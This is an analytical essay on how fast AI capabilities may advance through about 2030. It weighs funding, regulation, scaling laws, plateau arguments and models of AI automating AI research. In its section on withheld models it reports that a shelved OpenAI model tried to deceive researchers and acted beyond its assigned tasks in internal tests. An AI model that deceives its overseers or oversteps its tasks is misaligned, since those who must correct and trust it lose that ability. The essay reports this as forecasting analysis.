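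Even so, officials have already held models back. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it, according to Fortune (2026). The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will also shift control of Congress. A mandatory 90-day wait in 2027 looks unlikely while the president opposes strong regulation, but a serious incident could change that quickly. Short, improvised interruptions seem more likely than a lasting limit.

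### Models that developers withhold

OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar, in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it was given.

The decision to cancel the release barely affected the trend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and it scored about five ECI points higher than GPT-6 Astra. At the trend rate, the gain over the ten weeks between the two models would have been less than three points. Cancelling a single release delays progress by only weeks if the next model is already in development.

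Frequent cancellations would matter more, especially to forecasts about publicly released models. A company can keep using a withheld model internally, so public scores could flatten while research continued at full speed. A waiting period, by contrast, lets the company sell a new model immediately but keeps it out of research, so the public would see no gap at first and slower progress later. Forecasters who rely on public scores should check whether developers have announced models they did not release.

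### What a forecast based only on technology leaves out

The trends in METR's time horizons and in training compute come from years when investors kept funding AI and no government imposed a lasting limit on it. Forecasters who extend these trends assume, usually without saying so, that both conditions will continue. Estimates of power and chip supply also leave out funding and government limits, because they measure only what companies could build.

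The omission can change a forecast considerably. Suppose an analyst who looks only at technology gives a 20% chance that progress will slow or stop by 2030. If there is also a 20% chance of a funding stop by the end of 2028, and three in four such stops would slow progress, the total chance rises to 32%, before counting any risk from regulation. These inputs are invented, but an analyst who leaves out a funding stop has in effect set its probability to zero.

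The pace of AI progress also affects funding and politics. If new models disappoint, revenue and investment fall, which makes the technical slowdown worse. If models improve very fast, revenue rises, but so does political pressure for limits, as it did after the summer of 2026. Funding therefore tends to reinforce whichever trajectory is under way, while politics is more likely to restrain the fastest one.

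## The case for a plateau: what more compute still buys

Capabilities could level off even if developers get all the chips, electricity, data and money they need, because each increase in compute might improve models less than the one before. Several separate arguments support this possibility, and some have held up much better than others in 2026.

### What ten times the compute does to the error

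For a well-proportioned model with enough data, prediction error, or loss, depends on training compute roughly as

L = E + k/C^α

C is compute, E is again the unavoidable error, and k and α are fitted constants. More compute shrinks only the second term, the reducible error. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated α at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left by about 11% again.

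Later experiments gave larger exponents. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found 0.154, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later measured 0.093 on small models. The experiments used different text and split it into tokens differently, so the exponents are not strictly comparable. The last column of the table covers a 400-fold increase, from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to a run of 2e29.

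| Exponent | Cut in reducible error from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it | Cut from 400 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times | 26% |
| 0.093 | 19% | 1,700 times | 43% |
| 0.154 | 30% | 90 times | 60% |

Scaling laws predict diminishing returns, so a slow fall in a model's error does not mean the laws have stopped holding. Evidence for a plateau would be error falling more slowly than the laws predict, or models no longer becoming more useful even as their error keeps falling.

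### Why small changes in error can matter a lot

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with skill, so the same drop in loss can reflect very different gains in skill. For example, if a single token in a 1,000-token solution gives the answer, a model that learns to solve the problem and raises its probability for that token from 1% to 90% lowers its average loss by 0.0045. A model that learns almost nothing can lower its loss by the same amount if it raises its probability for every token by a relative 0.45%, perhaps by guessing phrasing a little better.

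Capability can also improve without a change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining still matters, because reinforcement learning for reasoning began to work only after developers had scaled models up far enough, according to Epoch AI.

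### The dispute over GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. It was expensive to run, and smaller models trained to reason beat it at mathematics, so many people concluded that pretraining was running out of gains. OpenAI chose a smaller training run for GPT-5 than its earlier pattern implied, which made GPT-5 a poor test of what a much larger run would do. Even so, when GPT-5 disappointed the same people that August, they took it as confirmation. The most direct evidence of whether pretraining was still producing gains was the loss of the underlying models, which OpenAI kept secret.

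In November 2026 OpenAI published that loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) argues that the results from GPT-4 through GPT-4.5 to later models confirm that pretraining still works. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

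The recent steep fall in loss may just reflect OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, the loss fell by about 0.045 a year, twice the early rate but less than a third of the recent one.

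Under either explanation, pretraining had not hit a wall in 2025, because OpenAI could not have caught up if more compute and better methods no longer reduced the error. The explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027, because if gw is right, the error should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog. The data come from one company and cover only code, so they cannot show that prediction improved as much for other text.

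### When reinforcement learning runs out of room

Hobbs and colleagues expected the fast growth in compute for reasoning training to end by 2026, as it neared total training compute. That implies progress would slow but continue. If every tenfold increase in this compute brings the same gain, slowing from tenfold to fourfold growth a year would reduce the yearly gain to log 4/log 10, or about 60%, of what it was. A doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 218 days if reinforcement learning were the only source of progress.

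The top ECI scores showed no such slowdown by November 2026. Faster gains from pretraining in the same months may have hidden it. Outsiders cannot separate the two effects without knowing how much compute each stage used. If reinforcement learning has nearly reached its limit and OpenAI's jump in pretraining was a one-time recovery, both sources of growth could slow together in 2027. The two together are a better argument for a slowdown than either alone, but the argument depends on gw's explanation being right and on other developers being in a similar position.

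Some analysts also attribute much of the improvement to longer reasoning at the time of use, which adds to the cost of every question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute, at a substantially higher running cost. Developers can make that switch only once, and it equals about 17 months of compute growth at fivefold a year. They can, however, train the next model on a model's successful long attempts, so that it needs less reasoning to reach the same answer. It is not yet known how much of the gain they can keep this way without the longer reasoning.

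### Skills that may not transfer

If the skills that reinforcement learning teaches don't carry over beyond checkable tasks, models could keep improving at mathematics and coding for years while hardly improving at other work. *We run out of data in 2028-2031* asks what it would cost to train models for every major job the way they are now trained for mathematics and coding, and whether models generalise more widely as developers train them on more varied tasks. The second question is hard for outsiders to answer because companies say little about their training data.

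The evidence for weak transfer is fairly good. The two models at the top of the ECI fell short of the employee standard on Epoch AI's office tasks, and gaps appear even within mathematics. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports being only about 50% more productive with AI, although it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. A 50% gain means the same work takes two-thirds of the time, so even if AI finished its share instantly, the rest, such as thinking of theorems and reorganising the argument, must have taken about two-thirds of the original time.

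But weak transfer need not stop progress if developers can afford to train models for many kinds of work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that models would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow progress but probably not prevent it from accelerating. Its case relies more on argument than measurement, and a plateau in work that is hard to check remains plausible until someone measures transfer directly.

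### Models that do not learn on the job

An employee gets better at a job by doing it, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. It therefore starts each new task without what it learned on the last one, except for any notes its users or tools saved. The ability to keep learning after training is called continual learning.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees a contradiction in developers buying environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, because this training would soon be pointless if a system that learned as people do were close. But a company that expected such a system in three years would still want a model that can use Excel now, so the spending is only weak evidence about what developers expect. Patel is pessimistic only about the short term, and expects explosive progress in the long term.

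The lack of continual learning limits what models can do, and the usual measures understate this limit. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, so its time horizon measure largely excludes what an employee learns in six months. Developers can partly work around this with longer inputs, saved notes and frequent new models.

Even a lasting failure to solve continual learning would not imply a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues assume that weaknesses in continual learning persist in their scenario of continued rapid progress, and their "Forgetful AI" is a variant of that scenario rather than of the one in which progress stalls. These weaknesses are a much stronger reason to expect AI to replace fewer employees than its test scores suggest.

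### Whether better methods are getting harder to find

Researchers can discover each improvement only once, and they have already found some of the easiest, such as removing duplicate text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and training data (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research has made models about 2.1 times as efficient (95% interval 1.4 to 5.7).

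These figures imply that steady progress has depended on rapid hiring. If research output is proportional to staff and hiring stops, the yearly efficiency gain would fall from 2.5-fold to 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Over four years, efficiency would rise about fivefold instead of 40-fold. Growth would slow greatly but not stop, and AI's contribution to research could offset some of the loss.

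The efficiency figure is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Estimates that agree may also be measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. Two are for training and the third is for running a finished model, so they do not confirm one another.

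Better data may also account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the model designs and datasets of 2019 with those of 2025 in small training runs. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, and newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year.

### How far better methods depend on growing compute

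Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the standard estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with individual innovations removed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. All of them together made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times that multiplying their separate gains would give.

They then compared the transformer at several sizes with the LSTM, the previous standard design, which reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Its advantage grew with scale, so the invention was worth more to a developer with more compute.

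| Source of the gain, extrapolated to 2023 compute | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Innovations whose value does not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from applying two ideas with more and more compute, and progress in methods would slow when compute growth slows. The total corresponds to methods improving about 2.1-fold a year. If only the remaining 12% continued at constant compute, they would improve by about 9% a year. That is the worst case, since researchers could still discover a new design, but it makes the earlier estimate that methods alone could sustain 39% of the former pace look optimistic.

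The largest models in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 rely on extrapolating across a roughly millionfold increase in compute. A small error in either design's exponent would change the 352 figure considerably. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of finished models, attributes frontier progress mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, and only a 7.5-fold gain to methods that developers share. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so private methods matter too.

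On this argument, a shortage of power, chips or money would slow progress more than a forecaster would expect if they treated compute and methods as independent. The argument gives no reason to expect a plateau while compute keeps growing.

### What the falling cost of AI shows

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is still falling very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. An OpenAI model from January 2025 correctly answered 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well at 0.04 cents per question.

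This is good evidence that developers are still improving efficiency, but it is of little use for judging progress at the frontier. Prices also reflect competition, better chips and companies' willingness to sell at a loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove the effects of competition and hardware, and estimated that the remaining efficiency gain was about threefold a year.

Costs could keep falling for a while after a plateau began. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, which makes an existing ability cheaper without creating a new one. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If frontier models stopped improving, they would reach no new scores, and the average rate of decline would probably slow towards the lower figure.

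### The sceptics after the results of 2026

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, are among the best-known critics of predictions of rapid transformation. They expect AI to transform the economy slowly, because firms have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators. They do not argue for a plateau, although people often cite them in support of one, and a fast rise in the ECI would not refute them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone drawn to their view by disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood it.

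Kapoor and Narayanan mostly criticize the evidence behind capability claims. In February 2026 the Berkman Klein Center (2026) described a paper by them and others that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind. In May, Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors replied in *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that Google had not defined what counted as human help, and that nobody had checked whether the agents copied existing code. Google had released neither the code nor the logs.

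These are fair objections to that demonstration, but the same reply accepts that it adds to mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no help. So by May 2026 even prominent sceptics were disputing how well companies had documented long autonomous work rather than whether it was possible.

Other sceptics do predict a ceiling. According to Hobbs and colleagues, these sceptics think models work mainly by sophisticated memorisation and interpolation, and that their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. On this view, progress would eventually require a more flexible kind of reasoning than current methods produce.

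Mathematics is a good test of whether models can only recombine what they have memorised, because they cannot have memorised a proof that is new. In September 2025 even Epoch AI, which expected scaling to keep working, said that models had not yet improved much at proving substantial new theorems unaided. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) also lists proofs of the generalised Riemann hypothesis among recent AI results. It is no longer tenable to claim that current models can only recombine what they have memorised, at least in any sense that would keep them from major discoveries.

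The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains that some sceptics answer each such result by naming a new test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls conservative colleagues once saying that AI solutions to famous mathematical problems would be a warning sign that would change their minds. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't answer every sceptical argument. Answers are easier to check in mathematics than in almost any other field, so these proofs are little help in judging whether skills transfer to work without a checker. People also still set the research agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat.

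The plateau argument therefore remains credible only for some kinds of work. Progress could flatten in tasks that depend on judgement or on months of experience in one job, while AI continues to improve at mathematics and software. A general plateau by 2030 would probably also require a failure in the supply of compute, which would slow the development of better methods too, because they depend on growing compute. An early sign of trouble would be if pretraining loss went back to falling by only about 0.022 a year during 2027 while ECI growth also slowed, even though developers were still training on much more compute.

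## The case for acceleration: AI that does AI research

Better methods have so far come from ever larger research teams, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. If AI can do the research, each improvement in AI also adds to the research workforce that looks for the next one, so progress could speed up without any hiring. An extreme version, in which years of progress take months or less, is called an intelligence explosion.

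*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large a workforce of automated researchers could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. If models did such work as well as experts at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that no computing power is used to serve customers.

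### The simplest growth model

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of compute. Economists often describe its growth like this:

growth rate of A = c × R^a × A^(−b)

R is research input and c is a constant. The exponent a sets how much extra research raises the pace, and it is below 1 if researchers mostly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises.

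With human researchers, R grows only through hiring, and without hiring the last term slows progress down. Suppose instead that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(a − b)

If a is greater than b, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If they are equal, growth is steady. If a is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

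Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b), so the next doubling takes 1/2^(a − b) times as long. When a − b is 0.15, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same rule as in the OECD's accelerating curve. The first doubling in the table takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as the current pace from software alone.

| a − b | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
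|---|---|---|
| −0.38 | 30% longer | 16 years |
| 0 | The same | 3.8 years |
| 0.15 | 10% shorter | 2.5 years |
| 0.39 | 24% shorter | 1.5 years |

The bottom row uses the averages that Chan and colleagues take from earlier research, 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b. At those values, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, so what takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks. Reaching that speed would take 30 months if the starting point were the eight-month doubling time that Hobbs and colleagues cite. Computing and physical limits would eventually push a below b, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

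### How good the estimates are

The averages come from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of the ratio a/b run from 1.2 to 1.9, and any ratio above 1 implies acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes a ratio below 1. Tadepalli estimates that doubling cumulative research makes models 2.1 times as efficient, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.1, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.5.

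The data behind these figures are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which is a poor measure of work inside companies. Compute was also growing fast throughout the period, so some of the apparent return to research may be a return to compute, which would make the true ratio lower than estimated. The transformer's advantage, for instance, is much larger in big models. The estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which biases them downward.

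Another limitation is that the estimates are for the cost of training a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running one. Economists have also tested this kind of economic model only on fields that grow by a few per cent a year, so applying it to an intelligence explosion means extrapolating far beyond those growth rates. The evidence leans slightly towards a ratio above 1, but a ratio below 1 would not be surprising.

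### Bottlenecks

The growth model assumes that AI does all the research. The main objection is that some of it will stay slow, and that this part will set the pace. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest as it was. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 80% of research becomes 20 times faster, that part takes 4% of the original total time. The remaining 20% takes as long as before, so the whole takes 24% of the original time and is about 4 times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

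| Share that AI speeds up | Overall, if that share is 20 times faster | Overall, if it is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.2 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 17 times | 100 times |

When AI does 80% of the research work, making it infinitely fast adds little to the speed-up, but raising its share to 95% more than doubles the speed-up. Acceleration therefore depends most on how quickly AI takes over the work that people still do.

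Tadepalli's model separates these two effects. Efficiency gains let a company run more AI researchers, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. In the strictest case, no task can substitute for another, and research moves only as fast as people finish their part. If that part shrinks in proportion to A^(−m), a fixed staff does research in proportion to A^m, and the condition for acceleration becomes a × m > b. Nobody has measured m, but with the averages above it would have to exceed 0.72. Each doubling of efficiency would then have to remove at least 39% of the work that still needs people, for example by cutting it from 20% of the total to 12%.

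Some steps also take time regardless of who does them. A frontier training run can last three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten it. Developers can improve an existing model in the meantime, which helps, though it is unclear how much. In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added training time to its model of AI progress, and the predicted take-off became somewhat slower.

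### Whether experiments need scarce compute

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the supply of chips for testing them grows no faster than before, most of the ideas will have to wait.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. When it is high, more researchers can make up for fewer chips by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity with two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes, so an explosion could happen on existing chips. Their other model accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments,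 and its elasticity was about zero. They had little data on research compute or wages, so their paper doesn't settle which model is right.

The answer depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Scaling laws are an encouraging precedent, because researchers found them with small models and they held for much bigger ones. The work of Gundlach and colleagues is less encouraging, because it indicates that a small test would have badly understated the transformer's value. More efficient methods do not solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute that experiments need but make the frontier models that the experiments have to imitate more powerful in the same proportion.

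OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules in August cut the chips in use for reinforcement learning on the company's Astra models by 59% in a week. Work on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, which suggests that chips were scarcer than ideas.

Most forecasters take a middle position, in which faster researchers raise the overall pace by less than their own speed-up, but they disagree widely on how much less. Ryan Greenblatt's formula, quoted by METR researcher Kwa (2026), calculates the overall speed-up by raising the labour speed-up to the power 0.55. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the pace would take a fivefold labour speed-up, compared with about eightfold in the AI Futures Project's model. It also disputes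 Anthropic's estimate, which implies that doubling the pace would take roughly a 40-fold speed-up. The last column applies each view to researchers who have become four times as productive.

| View | Labour speed-up that doubles the pace | Overall pace at 4 times the productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 1.6 times |
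| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times |

Two people who agree exactly on how much AI helps researchers could therefore still disagree about whether it is transforming the field.

### What controlled trials found

The best-known trial found that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks on their own projects, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust the self-reports that most later evidence relies on.

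METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers needed 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

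METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long their work had taken. METR is redesigning the study.

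As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial gets weaker as the effect it measures grows. There is no comparable trial of the models of late 2026. METR has turned partly to surveys. In one from May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more value they produced with AI. Kwa puts the typical answer at around twice as much.

### AI's share of the work inside laboratories

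Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on their own research. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and from OpenAI, except those in the second row. In that row, the earlier figure comes from Chan and colleagues and the later one from *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
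| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, November 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| How much faster Claude made a test training program run | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Days of agent work per day of human work at OpenAI | Under 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |

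These are large changes in a short time, but most of the rows measure activity. Another copy of Claude judged the success rates. The task of speeding up the training program had a fixed goal and an automatic score, and models do best on tasks like that. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

Evidence on research judgement is thinner. In one Anthropic experiment, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, using about $18,000 of compute. Two researchers had closed 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude for a better next step. Its best model's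 suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. Because the sample contains only human missteps, this is weak evidence of who has better judgement in general.

At OpenAI, humans still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

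Kwa tried to estimate a research speed-up from one of these figures, that Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the research output. The result barely changes if code and other work are poor substitutes, because Kwa infers the speed-up from how much code people chose to produce. It falls to about 2.5 if AI helps less with the most important code, and could be 2 or slightly less if AI also writes longer code for the same function.

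By Greenblatt's formula, a researcher speed-up of 2.5 to 2.8 times makes the overall pace 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. It is also close to METR's November estimate that the pace had roughly doubled from all causes. These estimates are not fully independent, since they draw on the same company, and its internal judgements can rest on very little evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had based its February verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

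Even a confirmed doubling would not show that a exceeds b, because research speeds up while AI is taking over more of the work, whatever the exponents are. That source of acceleration ends when there is little left to take over. What happens after that depends on the difference between a and b.

### From speed-ups to dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company automates coding and then AI research. Many readers took it as a prediction for 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's own median for the coding milestone was 2030.

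The AI Futures Project, where both work, has since built the AI Futures Model. It first estimates when AI will automate coding, then how quickly AI will acquire research taste (the skill of choosing good experiments) and how far the feedback loop will go from there. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to code.

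One way to date this milestone is to extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo assumed a doubling time of four months and required an 80% horizon of one year. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February 2026, about 11 doublings short of a 2,000-hour working year. At four months each, those doublings would take until autumn 2029. If each took 10% less time than the last, they would take until spring 2028. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, so the forecast depends on doublings getting shorter. Kwa found that changing the parameter that controls this shortening could move the model's date from 2028 to 2049.

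The required horizon is also a guess. Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one after seeing Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra suggests it could be short because people usually split a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks, so agents that reliably manage 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a project well can itself take months.

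In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project began relying mostly on a different method, which extrapolates the coding speed-up itself. The simple version assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's medians were a speed-up of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The speed-up minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The other rows change one input at a time.

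| Assumption | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | Spring 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | Autumn 2027 |
| Threshold of 32 | Summer 2028 |
| Speed-up in mid-2026 of 1.2 | Spring 2029 |
| Speed-up in mid-2026 of 1.04 | Early 2030 |

The threshold matters little here. The current speed-up matters more, but the trials can no longer measure it. The five-month doubling time is also shaky because it relies on Anthropic staff surveys, in which the reported figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median among heavy users, and the second is an average from a different survey.

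A third method extrapolates company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds reassuring. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Kwa, replaces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters with 8. It combines the growth equation with Amdahl's law. The automated share of research follows an S-curve as effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows, but never quite reaches 100%. A simplified version of the calculation starts with 37.5% of research automated in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range, and has effective compute grow 13-fold a year, his starting rate.

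| Growth in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 99% automated |
|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | End of 2028 |
| 17-fold | Autumn 2031 |
| 67-fold | Spring 2034 |

The first and last rows use the ends of Kwa's range, and changing this one assumption from one end to the other moves the date by more than five years. In the full model, this assumption and b, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, matter most.

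Kwa's model also shows that automating AI research need not produce acceleration. Late in the process, each doubling of effective compute removes between 15% and 37% of the remaining human work, below the 39% that the strict version of the feedback model required. Research output still rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, but improvements become harder to find so quickly that the growth rate of software efficiency falls. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to do 99% of AI research by 2032 and still expect something close to steady growth.

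### Where the forecasts stand

In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The summer update brought the dates slightly closer. Lifland said the biggest difference between them outside the model was probably intuition about how far coding agents would go. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster at the AI Futures Project, got a 70% chance by January 2030 from the model but lowered it to 60% because he thought the model was too confident.

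The group also judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The scenario's chapter on coding automation in early 2026 held up well, but China had not merged its AI projects as the next chapter described. The estimated research speed-up was also further behind schedule than most other measures. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

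All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no waiting period or other government limit. Such limits would cause delays, so a forecast that allows for them should put the milestone somewhat later. In January, Cotra estimated, without assuming the absence of limits, a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. METR doubts that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could do so, so this will almost certainly not happen by then, an outcome to which Cotra's estimate gave a 90% chance.

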